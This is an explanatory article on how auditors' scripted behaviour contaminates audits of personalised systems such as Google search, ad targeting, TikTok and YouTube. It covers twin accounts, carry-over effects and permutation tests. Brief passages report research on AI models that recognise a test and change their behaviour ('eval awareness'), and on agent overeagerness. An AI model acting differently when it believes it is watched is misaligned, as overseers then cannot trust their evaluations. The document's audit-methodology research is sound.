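# How an auditor's own behaviour changes what recommenders and chatbots show

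## Why an audit of a personalised system measures the auditor too

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large to browse. For example, it selects the next video on TikTok or YouTube, or the posts on an Instagram home page. Many recommender systems, and some chatbots, are engagement-optimised, meaning they choose their outputs by predicted or past user reactions such as watch time, likes, replies or approval. Because people react differently, they also see different things, and an outsider cannot directly see what the system shows anyone else.

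Researchers, journalists and regulators therefore test these systems from the outside. An audit, in this sense, is a systematic test that uses a system's inputs and outputs to learn how it treats people. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some under the name Emily and others under Lakisha, and compare the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms.

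Applying the résumé test's method to a personalised feed creates a problem that the résumé test mostly avoids. The feed records what the tester does and changes what it shows them next, whereas one employer's reply to a letter doesn't affect the next employer's reply.

### The feedback loop

*Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a report by the research firm Pattrn for the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes how a large recommender usually works. The software filters out content that breaks the platform's rules, picks a smaller set of candidates, ranks them by the user's predicted interest, and then reorders part of the ranking, for instance to add variety. It bases its predictions on records of past behaviour. Collaborative filtering uses the behaviour of similar people, so if two users have liked the same things so far, the system offers each of them what else the other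 liked. Content-based filtering compares items and offers more of those that resemble the user's earlier choices. Most platforms combine the two. The software then adds the user's next reaction to the record and predicts again.

A chatbot's replies also depend on history, because the model generates each one from the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user. A tester's early messages are therefore part of the input to every later answer.

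Compare a fixed classifier, say a program that labels photographs as showing a face or not. An auditor can submit the same thousand photographs on Monday and on Friday, in any order, and get the same labels, because no query alters the program. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, drew this contrast and wrote the personalised case as a function:

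A(S, H) → a probability distribution over content

A is the recommendation algorithm, which the auditor cannot inspect. S is the account's visible signals, the profile facts that the platform can see or infer, such as age, gender or location. H is the interaction history, which records every item the account has received and how the account responded. The behaviour policy, π, is the rule, script or prompt that determines how an account reacts to each item.

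At step t, the system draws an item from A(S, H), and the account reacts according to its policy π. The item and the reaction are added to H, so the next item may come from a different distribution. After a few dozen rounds, the auditor's record depends on both A and π. This is true even if the account scrolls past everything, since that is also a policy and a platform can count a skip as a reaction. The auditor of a classifier needs a good list of test inputs, but here the inputs are whole trajectories of items and reactions, and Morosini and colleagues point out that nobody can try them all.

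Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, attribute a recommendation to three causes: the algorithm, the information about the user, and the training data, meaning the records of many users from which the algorithm derived its current rules. The recommendation alone does not reveal which cause is responsible. They imagine an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. A standard measure of diversity would give the algorithm a poor score for the resulting feed, although the narrowness came from the user. Similarly, if an auditor scripts a test account to watch only dog videos, the auditor has largely produced the narrow feed that the audit reports.

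### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a feed chooses each video by drawing a token from a bag. For a new account, the bag holds 100 tokens, 2 of them for topic X. Whenever the account watches a video to the end, the feed adds 5 tokens for that video's topic.

An auditor studying X searches for X videos and completes 20 of them. That adds 100 tokens, all for X, so X now accounts for 102 of 200 tokens, or 51%. An ordinary user also completes 20 videos, but only one is about X. That adds 5 tokens for X and 95 for other things, so X accounts for 7 of 200, or 3.5%. The auditor can expect about ten of the next twenty videos to be about X, while the user can expect fewer than one.

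Both percentages describe the system accurately, but for different users, so it would be a mistake to report 51% as what the feed shows people in general. Contamination is the part of an audit's result that comes from the auditor's own actions and would be absent for the users the audit is about. If the audit is about ordinary users, 47.5 of the 51 percentage points are contamination, but none are if it is about people who seek out X and watch nothing else.

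Chance also affects the results. A third account might never search and complete every video the feed serves. Averaged over many such accounts, the share of X stays at 2%, because each draw adds X tokens in proportion to those already in the bag, but individual accounts diverge. About three in four would be shown no X video in twenty draws and finish at 1%, while the rest would finish at about 5% on average. An auditor who runs only one account of each kind cannot tell luck from a real difference in treatment.

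### Ways of running an audit

Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs. They had little hope for the most direct one, reading the platform's code, because companies guard their code and harmful behaviour may arise only when the code runs on particular data. The other four were scraping, the sock puppet audit, the crowdsourced audit, and the "noninvasive user audit", in which users agree to share their searches and results. This last design is close to what researchers now call data donation. The table also includes experiments that platforms run on themselves.

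| Audit type | How it works | Whose behaviour fills H |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | A program requests pages or search results and saves them, without trying to act like a user | Nobody's, or that of one logged-in account |
| Sock puppet | The auditor runs accounts or browsers, by hand or by program, that pose as users | The auditor's |
| Crowdsourced | Recruited people use the platform, often on set tasks, and record what appears | The recruits', plus whatever the tasks add |
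| Data donation | Real users give researchers a record of what they were shown and what they did | The users' own |
| Platform-run experiment | The company assigns real users at random to different versions of the system and compares the results | The users' own |

Auditors tend to have less control when they use more realistic methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) says in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms*, a British survey of methods for regulators, that scraping can describe outputs but cannot establish their cause. Sock puppets let the auditor vary one thing at a time, usually by comparing the test account with a control account that behaves identically except for the one thing under study. But the institute considers them at best proxies for real people. Donated data comes from real people and leaves the platform undisturbed,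 but Sandvig and colleagues saw no easy way to infer causes from it without random assignment. If a disadvantaged group gets worse search results, for example, there could be several reasons. Experiments by the platform give the firmest evidence of cause, but according to Morosini and colleagues they are rare and happen only when the company wishes.

### Five sources of contamination

The carry-over effect is the influence of an account's earlier actions on its later outputs. An account that looks up vaccines and then climate change may get climate results influenced by the vaccine search. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from machines in Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once, which rules out carry-over between runs. Auditors often want carry-over within a run, because many audits begin with a seeding phase, in which the account builds a history meant to show an interest.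 However, two accounts may finish seeding with different histories. To address this, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, introduced account cloning, which duplicates sock puppets from the same initial run so that they start the main test with the same history.

An unrealistic behaviour policy is harder to fix. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) went further than most in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They ran 68 accounts, seeding each for a day and then running it for 9 or 15 days on the For You page, TikTok's main feed. A language model classified every video from its description and a transcript of its sound. If the video fitted the account's assigned interest, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it; otherwise the account skipped it. On 350 hand-labelled videos, the model identified the four contested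 topics with 95% to 98% accuracy, which should be better than the hashtag lists of earlier audits. But identifying a video's topic accurately doesn't make an account react as a person would, and a viewer who likes and bookmarks everything that suits them is surely unusual. Other researchers have addressed the problem on YouTube by pairing bots that follow every recommendation with bots that behave like a real user.

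When the system under test is an AI model, the policy is often a second model that plays the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what such an automated auditor elicits can also depend on the context it receives, such as whether it has a real codebase to work with.

A fresh account is also an unrepresentative starting profile, because its H is empty while most people on a platform have been there for years. *Evaluating recommender systems* rates sock puppets as most useful for the first 10 to 20 interactions after someone joins, and warns that the findings become less valid the longer the period an auditor tries to simulate. A similar problem arises in tests of AI agents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares scenarios that an auditor builds from scratch with tests that continue a real working session from partway through.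 A judge could tell the built scenarios from real sessions, but could not tell a continuation from the session it extended. Auditors may therefore do better to start from a real history when they can get one.

Test accounts can affect one another through the training data. If one account's behaviour changes the system's rules, it can change what other test accounts and members of the public receive. Sandvig and colleagues left open how much false data an auditor could inject without disturbing the algorithm, though they expected large platforms to absorb it. The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees that the worry is "almost statistically irrelevant" on a large platform, provided the number of sock puppets stays small. This is probably right for popular subjects but less convincing for obscure ones. Collaborative filtering relies on similarities between users, and thirty accounts that follow one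 script and favour the same little-watched videos resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else. Akpinar and colleagues' "stability" metric could be used to measure this exposure. It is the largest change in one user's recommendation that can result from altering the data of a fixed number of other users.

Finally, a platform may treat accounts that look automated differently. Pecher and colleagues report that TikTok banned none of their accounts, despite its strong detection systems. That is good evidence that bans did not distort the audit, but weaker evidence that altered feeds did not, because an auditor can detect an altered feed only by comparing it with real users' feeds. Similarly, an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and *Audit tools of the trade* scores its audits for this "eval awareness".

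### Three questions an audit can address

Studies of recommender systems often reach opposite conclusions about whether the systems promote illegal content. *Evaluating recommender systems* links the disagreement to simulations that leave out users' choices. In the token example, which is a simple version of this disagreement, one team could publish 51% and another 3.5% without either making an error. The result depends largely on which of three questions the auditors were trying to answer.

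An auditor who asks whether a system can produce an outcome at all needs to find only one history that produces it. Akpinar and colleagues define "reachability" as the highest probability of receiving a given item that a user can attain by changing a limited number of entries in their own history. *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) describes registering a new account and searching for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi". Within 20 minutes antisemitic conspiracy theories had spread through the home feed. Instagram can evidently do this to a new account, even if the reporter's own behaviour influenced the feed. The reporter had liked nothing and followed nobody, but had tapped on some of the antisemitic posts among the search results and scrolled through accounts that shared them. Because taps and visits are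 reactions too, the experiment does not show that the neutral searches alone were enough.

Measuring the effect of an action requires comparing two conditions. In the token example, a new account that completes one X video has 7 tokens of 105 for X, or 6.7%. If it had completed some other video, it would have 2 of 105, or 1.9%, so the effect of that choice is 4.8 percentage points. An auditor can also hold π fixed and vary S, which Morosini and colleagues do on the platform X and call a policy-conditional signal response. Both comparisons have to be explicit, as does the comparison behind any claim of amplification, which means showing a kind of content more than a stated baseline would. No baseline is neutral. *Evaluating recommender systems* observes that even a purely chronological feed favours people who post often or live in nearby time zones.

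*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page for its investigation *The Looks Trap*, reports on TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about body image, the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations. This is alarming as a finding about what happens when an account's behaviour changes in this way, but attributing the whole rise to the change would require control accounts that kept to the old behaviour over the same hours. The figure also doesn't measure how many boys on TikTok behave as the scripted accounts did.

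How often ordinary users see X is an average over real people, with their own profiles, histories and habits, so estimating it requires knowing how common each kind of behaviour is. If one user in a hundred acted like the auditor in the token example and the other ninety-nine acted like the ordinary user, X would make up about 4% of what the feed offers them on average. Test accounts can't show what share of real users behave like the auditor. Platforms can measure such averages directly. YouTube publishes a Violative View Rate, which uses reviewers' labels on a random sample of videos to estimate the share of all views that went to videos that break its rules. The rate doesn't measure how severe the violations were, and it depends on how the reviewers interpret the policy. Outsiders need records from real users to produce a comparable figure.

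## Google search and web advertising: twin accounts and the carry-over effect

Auditors developed several of the standard defences against contamination while testing Google between 2012 and 2014. At the time, the public was worried about the "filter bubble", in which a search engine shows people only what it predicts they want. The writer Eli Pariser had reported that during the Egyptian revolution some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies. But two people can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013) pointed out that Google constantly updates its index, its data centres do not all return the same results, and it runs A/B tests, altering some results to see whether people click on them more. It also adapts results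 to the apparent location of the searcher's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

### How one search changed the next

The auditor's previous query could also change the results. From a connection in Boston, the researchers searched for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. Google returned the chain's Boston shop, but also a page about whether the chain had a shop in Hawaii. The researchers called this the carry-over effect. It probably helps people who refine a search in several steps, but if an auditor ran a long list of queries without a break, the results would partly depend on their order.

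To find out how long the effect lasted, they opened two browsers. In one, they searched for a first term, waited, and searched for a second. In the other, they searched only for the second. They varied the wait and ran the experiment 50 times with different pairs of terms. One pair was "test" followed by "touring". When less than ten minutes separated the two searches, the browsers had on average only seven of ten results for "touring" in common, and the first browser's results included pages about the Turing test. After ten minutes the difference disappeared.

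The researchers therefore waited at least 11 minutes between queries in all their later experiments. Their standard list had 120 queries, so one pass took about a day. Logging out would not have removed the need to wait, because carry-over also affected browsers without a Google account.

Waiting between searches removes an effect that real people encounter. Someone who looks up three related things in five minutes gets results influenced by the earlier searches. This carry-over contaminates an audit of how Google treats men and women, but it is part of what an audit of people's everyday search results is meant to measure.

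### The twin account and the noise floor

To reduce the other sources of noise, Hannak and colleagues made every account send the same query at the same moment, to one Google server address and usually from neighbouring IP addresses. They could not switch off Google's A/B tests, so they measured the noise that remained. In the gender experiment, for example, they created one "male" account, one "other" and two "female". The two female accounts had the same settings and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. This difference is the noise floor, and only differences above it count as personalisation. They took part of this procedure from a 2010 study of online advertising by Guha, Cheng and Francis, which also ran one profile twice.

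Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in an extended article with the same title, measured the noise between two identical browsers that ran 120 queries a day for a week. The two browsers' results had an average Jaccard index of 0.998. This index divides the number of results that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either, so two lists of ten that share seven results score 7/13, or 0.54. The average Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two lists and equals 1 when the order is the same, was 0.88. The browsers received almost exactly the same results but in a somewhat different order, which an auditor without a twin browser could easily have mistaken for personalisation.

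In the 2013 study, results for accounts that searched from different US states at the same time had an average Jaccard index of 0.91. One account's results on consecutive days had an index of about 0.9. If the auditors had tested Massachusetts on Monday and California on Tuesday, the one-day gap would have changed the results about as much as the distance.

To measure how much personalisation real people received, they then paid 200 people with Google accounts to let a web page run 80 searches through their browsers. Two nearly new accounts served as controls and sent each query at the same moment. The participants' results differed from a control's more often than the two controls' results differed from each other, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The 2017 article reported a gap of 15.8 points for 100 Bing users. Results near the top of the page varied least. Much of the difference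 on Google concerned location, especially in searches for shops, while results for factual and health queries hardly varied.

Some of the 11.7% may come from a difference in connection that the twin could not remove, rather than from the person. The participants' searches had to use an unencrypted connection, on which Google disabled some personalisation, while the controls used an encrypted one. Hannák and colleagues therefore called their figure a lower bound, but the connection itself also changed the results. When they compared an unencrypted browser with an encrypted one, the Jaccard index was 0.95 instead of 0.998, and tau was 0.79 instead of 0.88. They judged this effect smaller than the noise, which is true of the order of the results but not of which results appeared.

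To find the causes of personalisation, the researchers used accounts whose whole history they controlled. Logging in changed the order of results, and location changed both the order and the results themselves. Browser, operating system, age, gender and account history had no effect above the noise floor. To test history, the researchers used twenty accounts to imitate demographic groups, searching each day from each account for 100 websites popular with its group. In other versions, they also clicked on the results or browsed such sites directly. These accounts got the same results as accounts with none of this activity. The researchers suggested that carry-over might be the only way Google search used history at the time, though they acknowledged that they could not prove an absence of personalisation.

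An auditor's equipment can also contaminate the results. Nine of the 22 machines that the team rented from an Amazon data centre in Virginia received results meant for British users, apparently because a database had listed their IP addresses under the wrong country. The team stopped using Amazon's machines for the study.

### From one twin to random assignment

A single twin gives one reading of the noise, but it does not show how much the noise varies from one pair of accounts to the next. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, addressed this problem for web advertising. An information flow experiment changes what a system is told and tests whether its outputs change as a result. They noted that the 2010 advertising study had compared only three browsers, two alike and one different. With three browsers, the p-value of the test they recommend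 can never fall below 1/6, or 0.17, however different the third one's ads are. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

They recommended using more browsers and assigning them at random. Each browser starts with no cookies or stored pages, so it can pass for a new person. The auditor randomly chooses which browsers receive the treatment, such as visiting car websites, and which ones wait. The browsers will still differ in ways the auditor cannot see. One may start a fraction of a second earlier, or land in one of Google's A/B tests. But random assignment makes it unlikely that such differences will all favour the same group, and adding browsers makes it less likely still.

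Running the browsers in parallel removes time as an explanation, but it also lets them affect one another. Tschantz and colleagues tested this by having a browser visit car websites and then collect ads from the *Times of India*. In a randomly chosen half of the rounds it ran alone, and in the other half seven more browsers collected ads at the same time. Across four runs of the experiment, the main browsers received 37, 46, 58 and 57 different ads when alone, but only 25, 33, 47 and 52 when the others were running. Tschantz and colleagues did not rely on a significance test. They argued that anyone using a statistical method that assumes isolated browsers has to justify the assumption, and that this pattern makes it hard to justify. Plausibly, the browsers all draw on one pool of ads, which is limited by the same advertisers' budgets.

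Ads also came in streaks. Two browsers each reloaded a news page 200 times, and each received one kind of ad for a while and then another. Fifty ads shown to one browser are therefore not fifty independent observations, although many familiar statistical tests would treat them that way.

### Seventy ways to split eight browsers

Tschantz and colleagues favoured the permutation test, which doesn't require the ads to be independent or the browsers to be isolated. In an invented example, a random draw sends four of eight fresh browsers to car websites while the other four wait. All eight then load the same news page. The treated browsers receive 9, 7, 6 and 5 car ads, a total of 27, and the control browsers receive 4, 2, 1 and 0.

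Now assume that the car websites made no difference. In that case each browser would have collected the same number of car ads whichever group it was in, and the draw only attached labels to eight fixed numbers. There are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to choose which four browsers carry the label "treated", and all are equally likely. The auditor works out the treated total for each of them. Only the actual split reaches 27, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

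A less clear-cut result gives a larger p-value. If the treated browsers had been those with 9, 7, 6 and 4 ads, their total would have been 26, which two of the 70 splits reach or exceed, so p would be 2/70, or 0.029. Five splits reach at least 24, so a total of 24 would give a p of 0.071 and miss the usual threshold. These p-values are one-sided, which assumes the auditor predicted in advance that the treated browsers would get more car ads. If a difference in either direction would have counted, the opposite split, with the four lowest numbers labelled "treated", is just as extreme as the first result, and p for that result rises from 1/70 to 2/70.

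Spillover does not invalidate this calculation. For example, the browser with 9 car ads may have got some that would otherwise have gone to the browser with none. If the car websites had no effect, the same thing would have happened under any of the 70 labellings.

The test does require the accounts to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the treatment has no effect, every way of assigning the treatment and control labels to the observed results must be equally likely. Random assignment achieves this as long as the groups don't differ in any other systematic way afterwards. Running the treated browsers in the morning and the controls in the evening, for example, would violate this condition.

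Tschantz and colleagues also checked how often different tests give false alarms. They ran ten browsers at a time, in two groups of five, and left them all idle, so any significant difference between the groups was a false alarm. At the 0.05 threshold, a test should give about one false alarm in 20 runs. The permutation tests each gave one. The chi-squared test, which compared counts of individual ads and treated every ad as independent, gave 12. The 2017 search article also used a chi-squared test and reported p-values below 0.0001. Its main finding is probably safe, because it had 200 participants, but the p-values may make the finding look more certain than it is.

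A small p-value shows that the treatment probably changed something, but it is weaker evidence of how much. If the treated browsers took car ads away from the controls, the gap between the groups would overstate how many extra car ads the treatment would bring to a browser running alone. The test also doesn't show that a treated profile resembles any real user's. Few car buyers visit the top search results for "cadillac prices", "best limousines" and five similar phrases in one sitting, as the browsers in these experiments did.

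### AdFisher

For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built AdFisher, a program to run such experiments on a larger scale. Their hardware could handle only ten browsers at once, so they ran them in blocks of ten and randomly assigned treatments within each block. The permutation test reshuffled labels only within blocks, so it never compared browsers from different days.

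In the best-known AdFisher experiment, in May 2014, the researchers set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for half of 1,000 browsers and to male for the other half. All the browsers then visited employment websites. AdFisher used 900 of them to train a classifier, a program that learned to predict a browser's gender setting from the ads it received. The classifier was correct for 93% of the remaining 100, against 50% for pure guessing. Because the test data were separate, the researchers could search for any pattern without mistaking a chance pattern for an effect. The clearest difference was in ads from a career coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

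In later runs where the browsers set a gender but did not visit job sites, the classifier did no better than chance. The gender setting therefore had a detectable effect only in combination with the browsing history that the auditors' script had created. When Datta and colleagues repeated the full experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170 in May. All 48 went to the male group, but there were too few to establish a significant difference. The May experiment is good evidence that the gender setting affected which ads the browsers received, but it does not provide a stable estimate of how much Google's ads differed between men and women.

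In another experiment, 500 browsers visited 100 websites about substance abuse while 500 control browsers sat idle. The first group then received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed, and the controls received none. Yet Google's settings page, which lists a user's inferred interests, stayed empty for all of them. The authors suspected remarketing, which is advertising to people who have already visited a company's website. Watershed's own site was among the 100, so a single visit to it may have triggered the ads, and a person who read about addiction elsewhere might never have seen them.

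The browsers' empty histories may also have enlarged the effect. In July, the two most distinctive Watershed ads appeared 2,395 times when the browsers began with no history, but 1,624 times when all of them first visited ten popular websites. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. These were separate experiments, so changes in the advertising between them could explain some of the drop.

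Datta and colleagues did not claim that their results applied to users in general. They wrote that such a claim would require a random sample of users, along with their connections, browsers and behaviour, which was far too expensive. They also could not tell whether Google or an advertiser was responsible for the results.

### The same controls in later audits

Hoang and colleagues (2015) used both the simultaneous searches and the 11-minute interval in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*. Synchronised accounts are useful on almost any platform, but the interval was measured on Google search in the autumn of 2012. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over at the time. An auditor of another system, or of Google today, would have to measure the interval again.

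*Empire Amplifier*, a 2026 YouTube audit from Kyrgyzstan, cites the 2013 search study as its reason for using each sock puppet only once, and it ran every one in an isolated browser. An auditor could reuse an account by clearing its history between runs, but would have to trust that the deletion worked. The audit also kept to simultaneous testing, with 232 new sock puppets in the capital, Bishkek, and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. The share of Russian videos on YouTube's home page did not differ significantly between the two places.

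The team then used carry-over as a treatment, to imitate a parent who hands a phone to a child. A sock puppet watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, paused for five minutes and watched ten children's videos. As it kept browsing, it received more Kyrgyz recommendations than a puppet that had watched only the children's videos, even when the children's videos were in Russian. The finding is useful to parents, but its exact statistical significance is less certain because the model treats each puppet's recommendations as independent of one another, much as the chi-squared test treated ads.

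Single-use accounts can miss slow effects. Tschantz and colleagues kept two browsers visiting websites popular with women or with men, and Google's settings page took just over 30 hours to show a gender for either. Twin accounts also have limits, particularly on recommendation feeds such as TikTok's, where the feeds of identical accounts diverge and the noise floor changes during the audit. Accounts that follow fixed rules tend to behave predictably, which makes the findings harder to apply to real people. Morosini and colleagues therefore propose letting AI agents run the accounts.

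### Search personalisation since 2013

Later studies of ordinary web search mostly found little personalisation. During the 2017 German election campaign, more than 4,000 people donated their results for searches related to the election. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig concluded that these results left very little room for personalisation, and so for a filter bubble. This is strong evidence about those searches, because the histories behind them belonged to real people.

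*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* reached a similar result for the summaries that Google places above its links. The 2025 study compared questions about pregnancy and baby care across five US cities and found no significant differences in whether summaries appeared or what they contained. The researchers gave Google exact coordinates instead of routing their searches through other cities, because they did not trust such connections to convey the right location. The result may not apply to searches for shops or restaurants, since health queries were already among the least personalised in 2012.

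Browsing history may now affect Google's search results, although Hannak and colleagues found no such effect. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search results about the Israel–Palestine conflict, sent some bots to twenty websites before they searched. Their results varied more than those of bots without a history, but the difference was statistically significant only on Google, even though the bots had no Google accounts. The two studies used different queries and histories, so they do not show whether or when Google changed its practice.

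AI search adds another source of noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) therefore asks ChatGPT and Gemini every question twice under each condition. To test the effect of network location, the study collected 7,200 answers over connections in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. It then repeated the Canadian session three days later to measure how much the answers had changed.

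AI agents, which search and act on a user's behalf, appear to personalise considerably more than traditional search engines. In a case study in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), agents cited sources that matched the user's preferences or party affiliation. The paper describes agents as closer in this respect to personalised social media than to the search engines in earlier audits. Agents also respond to text that users normally do not see, such as descriptions of the agent's software tools, so two sessions are true twins only if this hidden text also matches.

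## YouTube: what changes when only the audit settings change

Auditors of Google search could wait eleven minutes for the carry-over effect to disappear, but auditors of YouTube usually create it on purpose by building a watch history. Teams have made different choices about which videos to watch, for how long and from what kind of account, and they have also reached opposite conclusions. Ledwich and Zaitsev reported in 2019 that YouTube steers viewers towards popular, mainstream videos, while Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2020 that it promotes niche and extreme ones. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, suspected that the audits' own settings explained part of the disagreement, so they changed one setting at a time and compared the recommendations.

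### The recommendation tree

In a typical YouTube audit, a sock puppet watches a training set of videos that represents someone's interests. It then opens a seed video, and the auditor records the videos YouTube recommends beside it. The puppet opens one of these, the auditor records the next list, and so on.

Nobody can record the whole tree. YouTube recommended at least 40 videos beside each video, so a tree ten levels deep has at least 40¹⁰ paths, or about ten quadrillion. A puppet can't go back and try another branch, because the videos it has opened are part of its history. Every path therefore needs its own puppet with the same training. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths per tree. One puppet always opened the first recommendation and another always opened the last. The other three followed routes fixed in advance that favoured the top of the list. Each tree yielded about 2,000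 recommendations.

The team made two training sets of 32 videos each. The niche set came from Reddit forums for climate sceptics, believers in a flat earth and similar groups, and its videos averaged 25,000 views. The mainstream set contained popular videos on the same topics, found through searches such as "flat earth debunked", and its videos averaged 5.9 million views. The team also used two seed videos, one niche and one mainstream. An earlier version of the paper, *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2023), describes the niche seed as a fringe political video about illegal immigration, with 7,100 views. The mainstream seed had 3.8 million views and was about "Slapgate", when the actor Will Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock at the 2022 Oscars.

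The team chose 32 videos because *It is just a flu* (2020), an audit of pseudoscience on YouTube, had found that 22 were enough to personalise recommendations. In that audit, a new account watched Covid pseudoscience videos one by one. After each video, the auditors reopened the same reference video and recorded its top ten recommendations. They stopped when all ten had already appeared in earlier rounds, which happened after 22 videos. This is rather weak evidence for a general minimum, because it comes from one account and one topic, and the recommendations could have stopped changing for reasons other than personalisation. The same auditors used 100 videos in their main experiments.

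### Subtracting the noise

As in the Google search audits, Chandio and colleagues synchronised the runs they compared and sent all requests from one location to the same server address. Puppets with different settings reached the same position in the tree within seconds of each other. This timing mattered because results varied a lot between batches, even with identical settings. The recommended videos averaged 7.84 million views in one batch of trees and 12.13 million in another.

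The remaining noise had to be measured. For each video that a puppet opened, the team calculated the average number of views of the 40 recommendations beside it. They then compared pairs of trees, position by position. Pairs with the same settings give the within-group difference, which plays the role of the noise floor, and pairs with different settings give the across-group difference. The effect of a setting is what remains after subtraction:

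effect = average across-group difference − average within-group difference

Suppose, in an invented example, that two trees with setting A average 10 and 6 million views, and two with setting B average 5 and 1 million. Trees with the same setting differ by 4 million. The four mixed pairs differ by 5, 9, 1 and 5 million, an average of 5. The effect is therefore 1 million, even though the two groups' averages, 8 and 3 million, are 5 million apart. The published effects are also smaller than the plain gaps between averages, so they are best read as a measure of how far a setting stands out from the noise. (This assumes that the team ignored the sign of each difference, as the published numbers suggest.)

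The team also measured, in the same way, how similar the recommended videos' titles and descriptions were and how evenly the recommendations were spread across channels.

### One video against thirty-two

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect (million views) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed video | Mainstream training set | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed video | Niche training set | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
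| Training set | Mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training set | Niche seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |

On average, changing the single seed video had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias, meaning that the latest video can outweigh many earlier ones. The seed video also affected which topics appeared. Trees that started from the Slapgate video contained celebrity scandals and health videos, while those from the immigration video were dominated by news, especially from Fox News.

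The comparison is slightly uneven because the seeds differed in topic as well as popularity, while the two training sets covered the same topics. The popularity gap was also wider between the seeds, at more than 500 to 1, than between the training sets, at about 240 to 1. The seed's effect was not always larger, since its effect after mainstream training (1.51) was smaller than the training set's effect with a niche seed (1.82). Even so, one video had a strikingly large effect after a history of 32 videos.

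Part of the explanation may be that the seed is both the latest entry in the account's history, H, and the video playing when YouTube fills the list beside it. The formula A(S, H) from the first section would need a third input for the current video. If YouTube mainly picks videos related to the one on screen, the seed would have a large effect even if YouTube gave every earlier video equal weight. The puppet then picks its next video from that list, so the seed also affects recommendations further down the tree.

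*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) provides some support for this explanation. The team trained each puppet by having it watch 40 videos on one of four topics, and opened the same video before and after this training. The share of recommendations on the assigned topic rose significantly for only two of the topics. On the homepage, where no video is playing, it rose for all four. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) also found that the list beside the video adapted to a change of interests within about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer.

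If a puppet watches conspiracy videos and then opens another one as its seed, the conspiracy videos recommended beside it may have little to do with the puppet's watch history. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 2021 audit by Tomlein and colleagues, which tested whether watching debunking videos could remove conspiracy recommendations. Tomlein and colleagues took the "before" reading beside a video that promoted a conspiracy theory and the "after" reading beside one that debunked it, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of video. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the same video for every reading, or by using the homepage.

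### How far down the tree the auditor looks

Depth had the largest effect. Recommendations beside the seed averaged 13.73 million views, compared with 5.97 million at the tenth level, an effect of 5.86 million after subtracting the noise. The deeper recommendations were also concentrated in fewer channels, with the spread falling from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about nine. An auditor who stopped at the first level could report that YouTube promotes popular videos, while one who continued to the tenth could report that it leads viewers to a narrower range of channels.

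We can't conclude from these figures that YouTube always leads viewers towards less popular videos. Most of the trees began with the very popular Slapgate video, which may explain part of the fall in popularity. A puppet at the tenth level has also watched more videos than one at the first, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this longer history from the effect of the route.

Chandio and colleagues compared always opening the top recommendation with always opening the bottom one. The choice made no significant difference to popularity or channel diversity, but it did affect topic similarity. They report no significant difference there either, yet their published interval, −0.08 to −0.03, excludes zero and so meets their own definition of a significant effect. Position in the list may therefore matter to an auditor who studies topics.

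### Settings with no detected effect

Several other settings had no significant effect, and for each one Chandio and colleagues recommended the option that takes less effort or computer time. They advise that auditors can keep YouTube's cookies in a browser instead of logging in, because YouTube may demand a verified phone number or a test that the user is human before it allows an account. Auditors can also load a video's address instead of clicking on it, and watch only part of each training video to save computer time.

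| Settings compared | Effect (million views) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in or cookies only | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Clicking or loading the address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| Watching 100% or 50% | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
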